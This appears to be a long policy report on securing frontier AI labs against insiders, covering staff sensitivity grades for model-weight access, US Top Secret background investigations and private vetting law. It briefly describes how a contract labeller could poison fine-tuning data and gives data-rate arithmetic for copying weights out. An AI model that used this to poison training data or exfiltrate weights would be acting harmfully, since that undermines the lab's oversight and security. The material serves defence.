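Researchers are best sorted by how many secrets each one knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would use their compartments to limit even a planted operative to one area at level 4, and at level 5 nobody would work in more than one of the top compartments. They admit that this separation is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

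A researcher confined to one compartment could reasonably have a middle grade, and research leads who can see several compartments a higher one. The assistants who keep those leads' calendars and notes may see nearly as much. A lab also has to count what a person's AI tools can fetch. According to prosecutors, Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, used internal tools to find out about executives' meetings. A grade based on his job title would not have reflected that access.

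#### Administrators and security staff

Some administrators never open a model file but can give themselves, or anyone else, permission to do so. RAND counts direct access to the weights as sensitive, along with any code or configuration that affects the security of the system holding them. By that standard, the people who run accounts, encryption keys and monitoring logs belong in the same group as the custodians. Dual authorisation helps here too, if the two people are independent, and rotating the pairs makes collusion harder.

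Staff who do the vetting are easy to overlook. A hostile intelligence service would want their files on colleagues' debts, relationships and foreign relatives to use for blackmail.

#### Outside data labellers

Labs hire large numbers of people through other firms to write and mark training examples. A low grade may understate the harm a single labeller could do. Labellers have no access to weights and little to methods, but one who writes 50 examples a day reaches 250 in a five-day week. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a finished model with extra examples.

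Deep checks on thousands of short-term workers abroad would be impractical. A lab can keep these workers' grade low by having a second labeller, from a different firm if possible, check a sample of each person's work, and by comparing each person's examples with everyone else's. The labelling firm's administrators are a bigger worry because they may be able to alter whole batches. RAND wants any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to match the lab's security, and Thiergart and colleagues would give SenL grades to outside developers' staff. A lab could write both requirements into a labelling contract.

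#### Cleaners and building staff

Cleaners are often alone in offices at night, where they could photograph a whiteboard or plant a recorder like the one at OpenAI. Grading jobs by the rooms staff enter instead of by their computer access would move some cleaners from the bottom to the top.

The simplest answer is to keep cleaners at SenL-1 and keep secrets out of the rooms they clean. In a Red Zone they would need an escort, and because two authorised people must always be present, each hour of cleaning would take an hour from each of two custodians, who might prefer to empty the bins themselves.

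### Grading a lab of 3,000 people

Suppose a lab has 3,000 people with a badge or an account, including contractors. It borrows the SenL numbers and, for the grades that the standard leaves to the companion document, writes its own definitions:

- **SenL-1:** ordinary office systems, or building work outside protected rooms.
- **SenL-2:** product code, or training examples that someone else checks.
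- **SenL-3:** some secret methods, or changes to training data that need a second person's approval.
- **SenL-4:** methods across several compartments, training data without a second approval, limited use of the weights, or personnel files.
- **SenL-5:** the ability to copy the weights, or to give someone that ability.

At first the lab works as many software companies do. Product engineers can read research code in a shared repository, and most researchers have standing access to the weights, meaning that their permission is always on, whether or not they need it that day. The lab then makes five changes:

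1. It moves research code out of the shared repository and divides it into compartments.
2. It replaces most direct access to the weights with software that runs approved operations without revealing the files.
3. It requires a second person's approval for changes to training data.
4. It splits control of the encryption keys among fewer people.
5. It makes administrators request temporary access, which a colleague must approve and which then expires.

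| Group | People | Grades before | Grades after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 900 | All SenL-1 | All SenL-1 |
| Cleaners, guards and building staff | 150 | All SenL-1 | All SenL-1 |
| Outside data labellers | 350 | All SenL-2 | All SenL-2 |
| Product engineers | 700 | All SenL-3 | All SenL-2 |
| Researchers | 500 | 300 at SenL-5, 200 at SenL-4 | 20 at SenL-5, 60 at SenL-4, 420 at SenL-3 |
| Data engineers | 80 | All SenL-4 | 10 at SenL-4, 70 at SenL-3 |
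| Infrastructure administrators | 220 | 120 at SenL-5, 100 at SenL-3 | 20 at SenL-5, 50 at SenL-4, 150 at SenL-3 |
| Security and vetting staff | 100 | 40 at SenL-5, 60 at SenL-4 | 20 at SenL-5, 80 at SenL-4 |

The totals change as follows:

| Grade | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-5 | 460 | 60 |
| SenL-4 | 340 | 200 |
| SenL-3 | 800 | 640 |
| SenL-2 | 350 | 1,050 |
| SenL-1 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

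The top grade shrinks by 87 per cent, from 460 people to 60, without anyone losing their job, which leaves an outsider fewer people to try who can hand over the weights. These numbers are invented, but the result would fit within RAND's caps for level 3. RAND allows up to 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to have direct access on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code against the weights with a limit on how much data comes out.

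In the example, 50 of the 60 researchers at SenL-4 work under such a limit, and the other ten are research leads. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, at which one person would need more than 80 years to copy out a 1-terabyte model. Compression and partial theft could greatly reduce the amount of data an attacker needs. If it fell to a tenth, one person would still need eight years, but an attacker who had taken over all 50 accounts would need two months.

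The reduction is real only if the controls work. If the system automatically approves every request for temporary access, the administrators effectively still have standing access, and the lab should put them back in the top grade.

Restricting access to the weights would also be inconvenient, because the lab would have to rebuild some of its tools. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, need full access to the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

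If the lab later adopted the SL5 standard and moved all its research into Red Zones, 480 of its 500 researchers would need an escort. Sixty custodians could not escort them all and still do their own work, and promoting the researchers to SenL-5 would make the top grade larger than it was at the start. The problem may be smaller in the kind of lab the Task Force mainly has in mind, which is close to automating its research and would have AI systems run many of the experiments. For a lab that still depends on hundreds of human researchers, the escort rule would have to change before the grades made sense.

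## What a top-level US government background investigation involves

The US government's deepest standard background check, the one behind a Top Secret clearance, was for many years called the Single Scope Background Investigation (SSBI). It is the obvious model for a lab that wants to vet the custodians of its model weights as thoroughly as a state would. Officials now call it Tier 5, the highest of five tiers, and are replacing it with a "High" tier, the highest of three.

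The government approved a three-tier scheme in 2008 but later adopted five tiers instead, according to William Henderson, a retired federal clearance investigator writing on ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances. The current attempt at three tiers is part of a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018. According to *Personnel Vetting Basics*, the new High tier also absorbs the old Tier 4, which covers high-risk jobs with no national security duties.

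By mid-2026 the change had reached few investigators. In April the FBI became the first agency approved to work to the new standards, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of the reform. A second agency has since followed, and the rest have until September 2027. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts more than 95 per cent of federal background investigations, offers the High tier only to "early adopters" and keeps Tier 5 as its ordinary product. Part of the delay comes from a new IT system for investigations, which the Defense Department began building in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. *Personnel Vetting* (2026), by the congressional auditors at GAO, reports that the department has missed several targets since. Most people who need a Top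 Secret clearance today will therefore still go through Tier 5.

### Sponsorship, forms and fingerprints

Suppose a defence contractor hires a machine-learning engineer for work that needs Top Secret access. She became a US citizen as an adult, and her father still lives in the country where she was born.

A candidate cannot apply for a clearance herself. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor her, usually after making a conditional job offer, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. She then completes the SF-86, the questionnaire for national security positions, which covers her homes, jobs, finances, close associates, foreign travel and foreign interests. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, she also certifies her answers and signs releases that let investigators obtain her records.

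A simpler form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, will eventually replace the SF-86 and two other forms that agencies have used for more than 30 years. DCSA had collected only about 300 of the new forms by the end of June 2026. It plans to use the form in every case by September 2027.

The investigation cannot start until DCSA has her fingerprints. Investigators use them to confirm her identity and search criminal records. This step would have made it harder for KnowBe4's North Korean applicant to use a stolen identity, because the applicant's fingerprints would not have matched the real person's. The mismatch could still have gone unnoticed if the real person had never been fingerprinted.

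### What investigators check, and how far back

The public text of the SSBI standard, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attachment B to Subpart B of Part 147*, dates from 1998. Agencies wrote newer Tier 5 standards in 2012 but restricted them to official use, as Henderson notes in another ClearanceJobs article. So some periods in the table may have changed, although his 2011 description of the investigation is almost identical.

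| Subject | What investigators do | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Verify every job, interview supervisors or colleagues from each job of six months or more, and account for any unemployment over 60 days | 7 years |
| Homes | Interview neighbours and review records | 3 years |
| Education | Confirm the latest or most important qualification, and interview teachers or others if the person was mainly studying | Interviews cover 3 years |
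| References | Interview four people, preferably ones who know the applicant socially | At least 7 years between them |
| Former spouses | Interview each one | Divorces in the last 10 years |
| Credit | Search credit bureaus for everywhere the person lived, worked or studied for six months or more | 7 years |
| Police records | Search the same kinds of places, plus the current home | 10 years |
| Courts | Verify divorces, bankruptcies and other cases | 10 years, in Henderson's description |

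Investigators also search the files of the FBI and other federal agencies, run a similar check on a spouse or live-in partner, and confirm the citizenship or legal status of close relatives born abroad. They have to find at least two of the four references themselves. A planted candidate can coach the friends she names, but she has less control over a former colleague an investigator finds.

An investigator also interviews the applicant to go through her answers and ask about gaps or contradictions. DCSA wants virtual interviews to be the default, according to its plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2028. That will save travel, but video interviews did not expose the false applicant at KnowBe4.

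If investigators find something worrying, they can widen the case and speak to relatives, doctors or the police. Henderson, who has read many case files, believes it takes a smaller bad debt to widen a Tier 5 investigation than a Tier 3 investigation, the kind used for Secret clearances. He thinks this is a mistake, because a worrying fact deserves the same follow-up at either level.

A polygraph is not a standard part of the process. Only agencies with approved polygraph programmes may add one, and it is most common in intelligence and law enforcement. An agency cannot refuse someone solely because an examiner judged the chart unfavourable; it also needs significant information. A later section covers polygraph accuracy.

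### How adjudicators reach a decision

The finished file goes to an adjudicator, a trained official who took no part in the investigation. Adjudicators in every agency work from the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence.) There are 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States
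- foreign influence
- foreign preference, meaning acting as though another country came first
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct, which includes honesty during the vetting itself
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Each guideline lists facts that count against a person and facts that can mitigate them. Unpaid debts are a concern under the financial guideline, but they matter less if they came from a job loss, a medical emergency or a fraud and the person dealt with them responsibly. Unexplained wealth is also a concern because it may be payment for spying. An AI engineer who has made several million dollars from company stock would have to show where the money came from, which should be easy.

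The adjudicator then looks at the person as a whole, considering how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, why they did it, whether they have changed and whether anyone could use it to put pressure on them. A RAND guide for applicants stresses that no single issue is automatically disqualifying. One issue can still be enough for a refusal, though, and the adjudicator has to settle any doubt in favour of national security. An applicant can therefore be refused clearance without anyone having shown that she did anything wrong.

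Hiding a problem tends to hurt an applicant more than the problem itself. Refusing to answer an investigator's lawful questions will normally end the application. Deliberately leaving something off the SF-86 may also end it, though an applicant who corrects the omission before anyone confronts her can still be cleared. Mental health counselling alone cannot count against her, and a second citizenship does not disqualify her by itself.

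Adjudicators can also approve someone with a warning about future conduct. They can recommend approval as an exception when specific safeguards can manage a concern that would otherwise justify refusal. Agencies may weigh the same facts differently, because one may accept a risk that another would not.

### How one answer is weighed: a father abroad

The engineer's form lists a father who lives in a foreign country and whom she phones every week. This falls under the heading of foreign influence, and the main fear is that somebody could threaten or reward him to put pressure on her. She may be loyal and still be vulnerable to such pressure.

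The adjudicator first asks whether the contact creates a heightened risk. That depends heavily on the father's position and on the country, especially whether it is known to target Americans for sensitive information. A foreign intelligence service could make much more use of a manager at a state-owned chip company in a country that spies on American firms than of a retired schoolteacher in a friendly country. The adjudicator would also ask about property or business interests in the father's country.

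Three kinds of facts can mitigate the concern. The relationship, the country and the father's work may make it unlikely that she will ever have to choose between his interests and those of the United States. Her ties to the United States may also be so deep and long-standing that she would choose it if she had to, and a husband, children and fifteen years of work in California would help show this. Contact can also be harmless if it is casual and infrequent, but weekly calls to a parent are neither.

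If the parent is the schoolteacher, approval looks likely as long as nothing else is wrong. If the parent is the chip manager, the applicant's case rests almost entirely on her American ties, and the rule about doubt works against her. Applicants who give the same answer on the form, that a parent lives abroad, can therefore get different results.

FEDCAS (2019), Henderson's consultancy for clearance applicants, points out that the SF-86 has questions about foreign ties but none about facts that would make them less worrying. She can improve her chances by putting those facts in the optional comment boxes. Hiding the father would count against her much more than her tie to him.

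### Refusal and appeal

Walsh and colleagues tell applicants that they may have a right to appeal and that the procedure varies by agency. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 sets a minimum for clearances. The agency has to explain its decision in writing as fully as national security allows. The person can ask for the documents behind the decision, bring a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing and appeal to a panel of at least three people.

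Challenging a clearance refusal in court is much harder. SEAD 4 creates no right that a person can enforce there, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) leaves the merits of a refusal largely to the executive branch. The employer may withdraw the job offer in the meantime.

### How long it takes

In 2026, a DCSA official told contractors that a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee was taking an average of 243 days, ClearanceJobs reported. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation took 97, and the adjudication that followed took 126, more than half of the total.

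These averages cover every case, whereas agencies used to report only the fastest 90 per cent, so the newer numbers look worse than they are beside the older ones. On the old measure, first Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to GAO figures in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. By early 2026 the figure for high-risk cases across the government had fallen below 150 days, and the target had dropped to 75.

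The direction is probably right, but the exact numbers may be less accurate. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports significant reliability problems in the timeliness data. For the same quarter of 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's main report gives an average of 67 days for DCSA's fastest 90 per cent of high-risk investigations, while its *Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60.

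### Interim access

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's (ODNI) *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* allow an agency to make a preliminary determination once investigators have finished a first set of high-value record checks. The agency may then let the person start work before the final decision, which can include temporary access to classified information. About 80 per cent of workers start this way, though only around half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. For high-risk jobs, a preliminary determination took about 24 days in mid-2026.

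The engineer may not get an interim clearance, because any security concern must be resolved before the investigation, and a concern about a foreign parent often takes the investigation to resolve. She could wait the full eight months while a colleague with no relatives abroad starts in the first month.

Interim access also lets people work in sensitive jobs long before their checks are finished. One of President Trump's close aides worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process, according to an MS Now report that the Homeland Security Newswire article describes. The aide has since received a clearance. A lab that adopts interim access would need it to expire automatically on a set date, or a busy manager will let it continue.

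### What it costs

DCSA bills the federal agencies that order investigations. The list published by DCSA (2025) gives these prices from October 2026:

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Tier 5 investigation | $5,890 |
| Tier 5 investigation with faster service | $6,361 |
| Tier 5 investigation with adjudication, for the Defense Department | $6,240 |
| Extra checks abroad, when a case needs them | $990 |
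| New High tier investigation, with typical extra checks included | $6,000 |
| Tier 3 investigation, for Secret access | $455 |
| Continuous vetting | $6.95 a month, or $7.90 with adjudication for the Defense Department |

The engineer's investigation would cost $6,880 if it needed checks in her father's country. At the basic price, investigating the 60 people in the top grade of the last section's invented lab would cost about $353,000. That is little for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars or more on training a model, so price does not keep labs from using the system.

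### Continuous vetting after approval

Until recently, a person with Top Secret access went through a new investigation about every five years. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and relies on continuous vetting instead. Automated checks cover seven kinds of information: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records, and their own agency's information on their eligibility. The person also updates the questionnaire every five years.

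In mid-2026, 78 per cent of the people counted by the Performance Accountability Council were in continuous vetting, and the council does not expect to cover everyone until September 2028. Walsh and colleagues, however, write that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now enrolled. By the council's figures, most of the people not yet enrolled work outside national security. In public trust jobs without national security duties, 54 per cent were enrolled. People in national security jobs were already in the system, though not yet in its final version. About 984,000 of those enrolled work for contractors.

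An alert is useful only if somebody follows it up. Between April and June 2026, the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Contractors complained to DCSA that they could not reliably predict how long an alert would take to resolve. Some of the people flagged were still working in trusted positions, and others could not move to a new project until someone closed their case.

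Some important events may never trigger an alert, so people with Top Secret access must report certain things themselves, including involvement in a foreign business, a foreign bank account, a foreign flatmate, a marriage and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. Such a rule would have required Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, to declare his Chinese start-up. He might not have done so, and Henderson doubts that automated checks would have revealed it. Still, a duty to report gives an employer clear grounds to act when it discovers that an employee has not complied.

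The checks stop when someone leaves government work, so they offer no protection for algorithmic insights that a former employee still remembers.

### Why a lab cannot simply send its staff

A security clearance gives someone access to classified information. The sponsoring agency must confirm that the person's duties require that access, and even a cleared person may see only what those duties require. Most of what a frontier lab wants to protect is not classified. An employee who guards model weights may hold something worth billions of dollars to a foreign state, but if they don't need classified information for their work, no agency has grounds to sponsor them.

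A classified contract would let a lab get clearances only for the people who work on it. Under the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the federal rulebook for contractors with classified work, companies must keep clearance requests to the minimum they need and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. A lab with one small defence project could clear the dozen engineers on that project, but not every researcher who knows how its next model works.

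The citizenship requirement rules out many others. Under Executive Order 12968, only US citizens can hold a clearance, apart from a narrow form of limited access for some foreign nationals. Frontier labs recruit researchers worldwide, and some of the people with the widest knowledge of a lab's methods would not qualify, however trustworthy they are.

The government could extend these investigations to some lab staff. SEAD 4 also covers the sensitive jobs without classified access described in the last section, as long as the job is within an agency or supports one. If an agency treated protecting certain weights as work in its support, it might be able to put the custodians through the same investigation. The directive also covers people in private companies who need classified information under a separate government programme, which might suit a few security managers who receive briefings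 on foreign threats. Neither route would cover most of a lab's researchers.

### How a lab obtains a facility clearance

Before any of its staff can work with classified information, the company itself needs a facility clearance, DCSA's finding that it is eligible for such work. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* describes the main steps:

1. A government contracting office or a cleared contractor sponsors the company and shows that a specific contract needs classified access. The company cannot nominate itself.
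2. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its documents. They include its founding papers, a chart of who owns and controls it, a security agreement with the government, a declaration of foreign interests and a list of key managers.
3. DCSA examines the whole corporate structure, including parent companies and private equity investors, for foreign ownership, control or influence.
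4. The key managers obtain personal clearances. They include the senior manager in charge, the security officer and the official who runs the insider-threat programme.
5. DCSA decides, and its representatives continue to inspect the company's security afterwards.

A start-up with a simple structure and American owners may find this merely tedious. Frontier labs could find the third step hardest because they have raised enormous sums from many outside investors, some of them foreign. A chief executive who is not a US citizen would be a problem at the fourth step.

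Facility clearance also benefits a lab by requiring it to appoint a security officer, run an insider-threat programme and accept outside inspection. But those duties apply to the classified work, so a company could meet them all and still keep its unclassified model weights on a poorly protected server.

### What the company still may not ask

The government vets the employee and normally tells the company whether she is eligible, but the company does not get to read the findings, such as what her neighbours or former husband said about her. The company's security officer may review her SF-86 form before it is submitted, but only to check that it is complete. Under the operating manual, the company must tell her this in writing and may not use her answers for anything else, so her manager cannot check the form for debts or family details before deciding on a promotion.

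A clearance also does not entitle the company to repeat the government's questions for its own purposes. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from asking staff to take a lie-detector test. It lets federal agencies, but not the contractors themselves, test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes. Laws against discrimination on grounds such as national origin and disability still apply to the company's decisions, so the company needs its own lawful reason to ask a cleared engineer about her medical history or relatives.

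## Vetting staff without a government clearance

A lab with no classified contract can still do much of what a federal background investigation does, as long as the candidate consents and employment law allows it. Suppose the engineer from the last section, a US citizen whose father lives abroad, applies to a frontier lab to be a weight custodian. No agency will sponsor her, so the lab has to make its own decision.

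In the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe what such vetting should include. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the lab checks the answers against sources that a private company may lawfully use. Other requirements rise with the job's sensitivity level:

| Grade | Vetting | Monitoring | Agreement the person signs | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
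| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline checks and Private SF-86 | Periodic criminal checks; account audits | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | Every 18 months at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | Closer than SenL-2 | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Between the two intervals |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the candidate and referees | Closer than SenL-3 | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of dual authorisation | Between the two intervals |
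| SenL-5 | Interviews, as at SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of how the person uses compartmented systems | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave | Every 13 months |

Staff sign the agreement again every year, at each rescreening, and whenever the agreement or their grade changes. A companion document from November 2025 contains the detailed procedures and decision criteria.

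### Identity, records and disclosure

The lab should confirm a new engineer's identity before running a background check, because the check only looks up the person named on the form. An applicant using a false identity passed KnowBe4's check for this reason. E-Verify, the federal system for confirming the right to work, can also approve a thief who supplies someone else's genuine details. The lab can ask the engineer to bring her passport to an office and compare her face with the photograph stored on its chip, which the issuing government has signed electronically. Someone who interviewed her should also meet her on her first day, in case a different person turns up for work.

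The UK Government's *HMG Personnel Security* (2017) describes a model for basic record checks, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard. This minimum for new staff stops short of a clearance and covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and any criminal convictions that the person still has to declare. The same checks take more work in the United States, where private employers have no complete national database of criminal records to search. The lab, or a firm it hires, has to search court records in each place where the candidate has lived. It should also confirm the candidate's degree with the university and call former employers on numbers it has found itself.

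The Private SF-86 would cover what public records miss, such as close associates and foreign interests. The lab should leave out the government's questions about mental health, because disability law limits what an employer may ask and the answers would rarely help.

Such a file is dangerous to keep because anyone who stole a lab's files would learn which employees were in debt and whose parents lived within reach of a hostile government. A talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, uses the SF-86 as an example of something a country would not want its adversaries to get. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-investigation records on more than 21 million people.

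That is a strong reason to question the rule that staff at every grade fill in the form. In the invented lab of 3,000 people, 2,100 are at SenL-1 or SenL-2, so 70 per cent of the files would concern people who can do comparatively little harm. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which is mainly about foreign staff, recommends a lighter approach. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking would get a closer review, and the few who could move raw weights would get the closest. If the invented lab collected detailed forms only from SenL-3 upward, it would hold 900 instead of 3,000.

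### Foreign contacts and money

The lab can model its questions about foreign ties on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military technology. One provision lets some companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct suggesting that the person might pass technology on.

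These questions are about what a person does, so the lab can ask them of everybody in the same grade, including people born in the United States. The engineer would list her weekly calls to her father, and the lab would then ask whether he works for the state. An American-born colleague who consults for a foreign investment fund would have to list that work too.

A credit report shows debts and missed payments, but not bank balances, outside income or shares in a private company. It could reveal that an employee is desperate for money, but it wouldn't show payments from an outsider, so the lab has to ask about outside income and business interests directly. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover a custodian.

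### Interviews and the decision

At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the lab interviews the engineer about gaps and contradictions in her answers, then speaks to her referees and verifies who they are. It should also find at least two referees she did not name, as federal investigators do. Former managers may be reluctant to help, since many companies confirm only employment dates and job titles because they fear lawsuits.

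Somebody other than the hiring manager should then decide, using criteria the lab wrote before it had any candidate in mind. For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests adapting the government's adjudicative guidelines, particularly those on foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Trellix's *Insider Risk Policy* (2026), an internal policy at a cybersecurity company, groups its warning signs under seven headings:

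- career and performance at work
- compliance with security rules
- technical activity
- finances
- drugs and alcohol
- personal conduct
- criminal conduct

Foreign preference is a poor criterion for a private lab. A French researcher may well put France first, and the lab knew their nationality when it hired them. The company needs staff who will keep its secrets from every government and competitor not entitled to them. Government clearance guidelines on a person's honesty, finances and handling of protected information are much easier to apply to a private lab.

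Private vetting has an advantage in doubtful cases. An applicant who is refused a federal clearance can lose the job, whereas a lab can deny an engineer a custodian's access and still employ her at SenL-3, where the same doubt matters less.

### Access while the checks run, and rescreening

Under the standard, a lab may grant provisional access before vetting is finished if it adds compensating controls. The simplest control is to start the engineer on work at a lower grade. If the lab needs her on the weights sooner, it can give her access that expires on a fixed date and have a fully vetted custodian approve each operation. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation particularly important because private vetting has limited effectiveness against sophisticated adversaries. That limitation is also a reason to keep requiring dual authorisation after she passes vetting.

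Rescreening all 3,000 people in the invented lab at the standard's intervals would take at least 2,000 checks a year, or about eight every working day. Only about 55 of these would be for the 60 custodians, while about 700 would be for people at SenL-1. The intervals are oddly similar, since a custodian is rechecked only about 40 per cent more often than a receptionist. A lab could reasonably rescreen office staff every three years and use the time saved to check custodians every six months, as RAND recommends for people with access to weights.

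The lab also has to rescreen people who move to a higher grade and people whose behaviour sets off an alert. It can suspend their access while it investigates.

### What the government can see and a company cannot

| Subject | Federal investigator | Private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Searches fingerprints in the FBI's files | Generally cannot, except in industries such as banking where a law allows it |
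| Intelligence and security files | Searches the files of the FBI and other agencies | No access |
| Foreign travel | Receives automated travel alerts | Relies on the person's account and passport stamps |
| Money | Sees credit reports and alerts about suspicious transactions | May buy a credit report with permission; banks may not disclose suspicious-activity reports |
| Neighbours and former spouses | Interviews them routinely | May ask, but they have little reason to answer |
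| False answers on the form | Can lead to up to five years in prison | Can lead to dismissal |
| Polygraph | Some agencies may use one | Federal law forbids it in most cases |
| After approval | Runs continuous checks on seven kinds of information | Can buy alerts about court and credit records |
| Refusal | Gives written reasons, as far as security allows, and a right of appeal | Usually owes no reasons unless an outside firm's report played a part |

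The gap between private vetting and a government clearance matters most for candidates planted by a state. The state can give its candidate a real degree, real jobs and a clean credit history, all of which will pass a private check. The evidence against such a person may exist only in intelligence files or travel records. Two private interviews may expose a badly prepared cover story, but probably not a well-prepared one.

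The company has better evidence than the government about someone who turns dishonest after joining, because it can see badge records, file downloads and complaints to managers. According to the US government guidance on which Thiergart and colleagues base their standard, some insider crimes follow a pattern of resentment or conflict with colleagues. The guidance recommends combining personnel records with technical monitoring, and involving lawyers because of the privacy risk.

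### The consumer-report laws

Two laws govern what happens when a US employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers much more than credit, including reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. It imposes duties at three points:

1. Before ordering a report, the employer must tell the person in a separate written document and get written permission.
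2. Before refusing a job because of the report, even in part, the employer must give the person a copy and a summary of their rights.
3. After refusing, it must name the firm that supplied the report and explain how to dispute mistakes.

California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, also has the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation, get written authorisation and let the person ask for a copy of the report. The engineer can therefore see the report even if the lab hires her, whereas federal law requires the employer to supply a copy only when it is about to turn her down. ICRAA also keeps most criminal convictions more than seven years old out of the report, though federal investigators search police records going back ten years. An employer that violates ICRAA may owe an individual at least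 $10,000.

Vetting staff in-house avoids only part of this. A California employer that itself collects public records about someone's character must normally give that person a copy within seven days. The state's general privacy law also lets employees ask what personal information their employer holds. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring under California's laws and Illinois's biometric privacy law among their unresolved problems.

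Both consumer-report laws have looser requirements when an employer orders a report because it suspects an employee of misconduct, so a lab investigating unexplained downloads need not warn the suspect first. This exception does not help with job applicants, whom the lab usually has no particular reason to suspect.

### Should candidates see what the check found?

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-partisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ICRAA can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security quotes him as saying that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

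Suppose an outside firm finds that the engineer co-wrote a paper with a scientist at a foreign military university. If a foreign service sent her, it would learn from her copy of the report which clue had given her away, and its next candidate would have no such paper. A lab that foresees this may decide not to order the check. The objection is sound, but ICRAA does not forbid the check itself, and a firm can often state a finding without revealing how it reached it.

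Suppose the paper was by someone else with the same name. This mistake is common in background checks, especially with Chinese names, because many people share the same spelling in Roman letters. If the engineer sees the report, she can clear it up in five minutes. Otherwise the lab loses a good candidate, she never learns why, and the firm may sell the same error to her next prospective employer.

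A company could also misuse the information. A manager who wants to get rid of a troublesome employee, for instance one who has complained about safety, could use a file on that person's debts, friends and travel. Giving employees the right to a copy of their file makes that harder to do quietly.

Under the FCRA, a federal agency may withhold a report in a national security investigation if the agency's head makes written findings, for example that disclosure would compromise classified information. Private employers have no such exception. But if Congress simply removed ICRAA's rights for lab staff, they would have less protection than people refused a clearance, who at least get reasons and an appeal.

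Just Security suggests two ways around the problem. Congress could override only the state's procedural requirements, and only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Or the government could keep sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation on access. Either option would protect the sources but would not, on its own, help someone wrongly matched to another person's record. Either would be better with a reviewer, independent of the hiring team, who could see the evidence and hear the candidate's reply.

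### Reporting contacts and travel

A duty to report foreign contacts, which begins at SenL-3, is useful only if staff know which contacts to report. Many researchers have friends, relatives and co-authors in several countries and could not report every conversation. The lab could ask them to declare close or continuing ties once, and then to report new ties, contact with foreign officials, and anyone who offers money or a job or asks about confidential work.

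Such a rule would cover approaches like the Saudi royal's alleged attempts to recruit Alfozan, and the SenL-3 limits on second jobs would cover companies like Ding's.

Starting at SenL-4, staff notify the security team when they travel, so that the team can brief them, lend them a clean laptop and ask afterwards whether anything odd happened. The team should keep this conversation friendly, because the people it most needs to hear from may be frightened. An employee who is being blackmailed over a small breach and expects to be fired for it has a strong reason to keep quiet, so a lab should promise lenient treatment to people who report early.

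### Leaving the company

A departing employee may still have live accounts, company equipment and valuable knowledge. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security*, part of the US government's security requirements for cloud services, includes the standard steps for departures. The employer disables access within a set time, cancels credentials, holds an exit interview, recovers its property and keeps control of information the person managed. The employer also reminds the person of any legally binding duties that continue after they leave.

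When a custodian resigns, the lab should remove their access to the weights that day, even if they work another month. It should also review logs from well before the resignation. Ding finished copying files to his private account months before he left Google, so a review of only his last two weeks would have missed the copying.

The standard's post-employment restrictions for custodians are likely to conflict with California law, which voids almost all agreements not to work for a competitor. A lab can hold former staff to confidentiality and sue over stolen trade secrets, but it cannot stop a custodian from joining a rival immediately after leaving. It can keep the person on the payroll for some months without access, which is expensive but may be reasonable for a group of 60. None of these agreements may prevent staff from reporting suspected crimes to the authorities.

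### Government help without clearances

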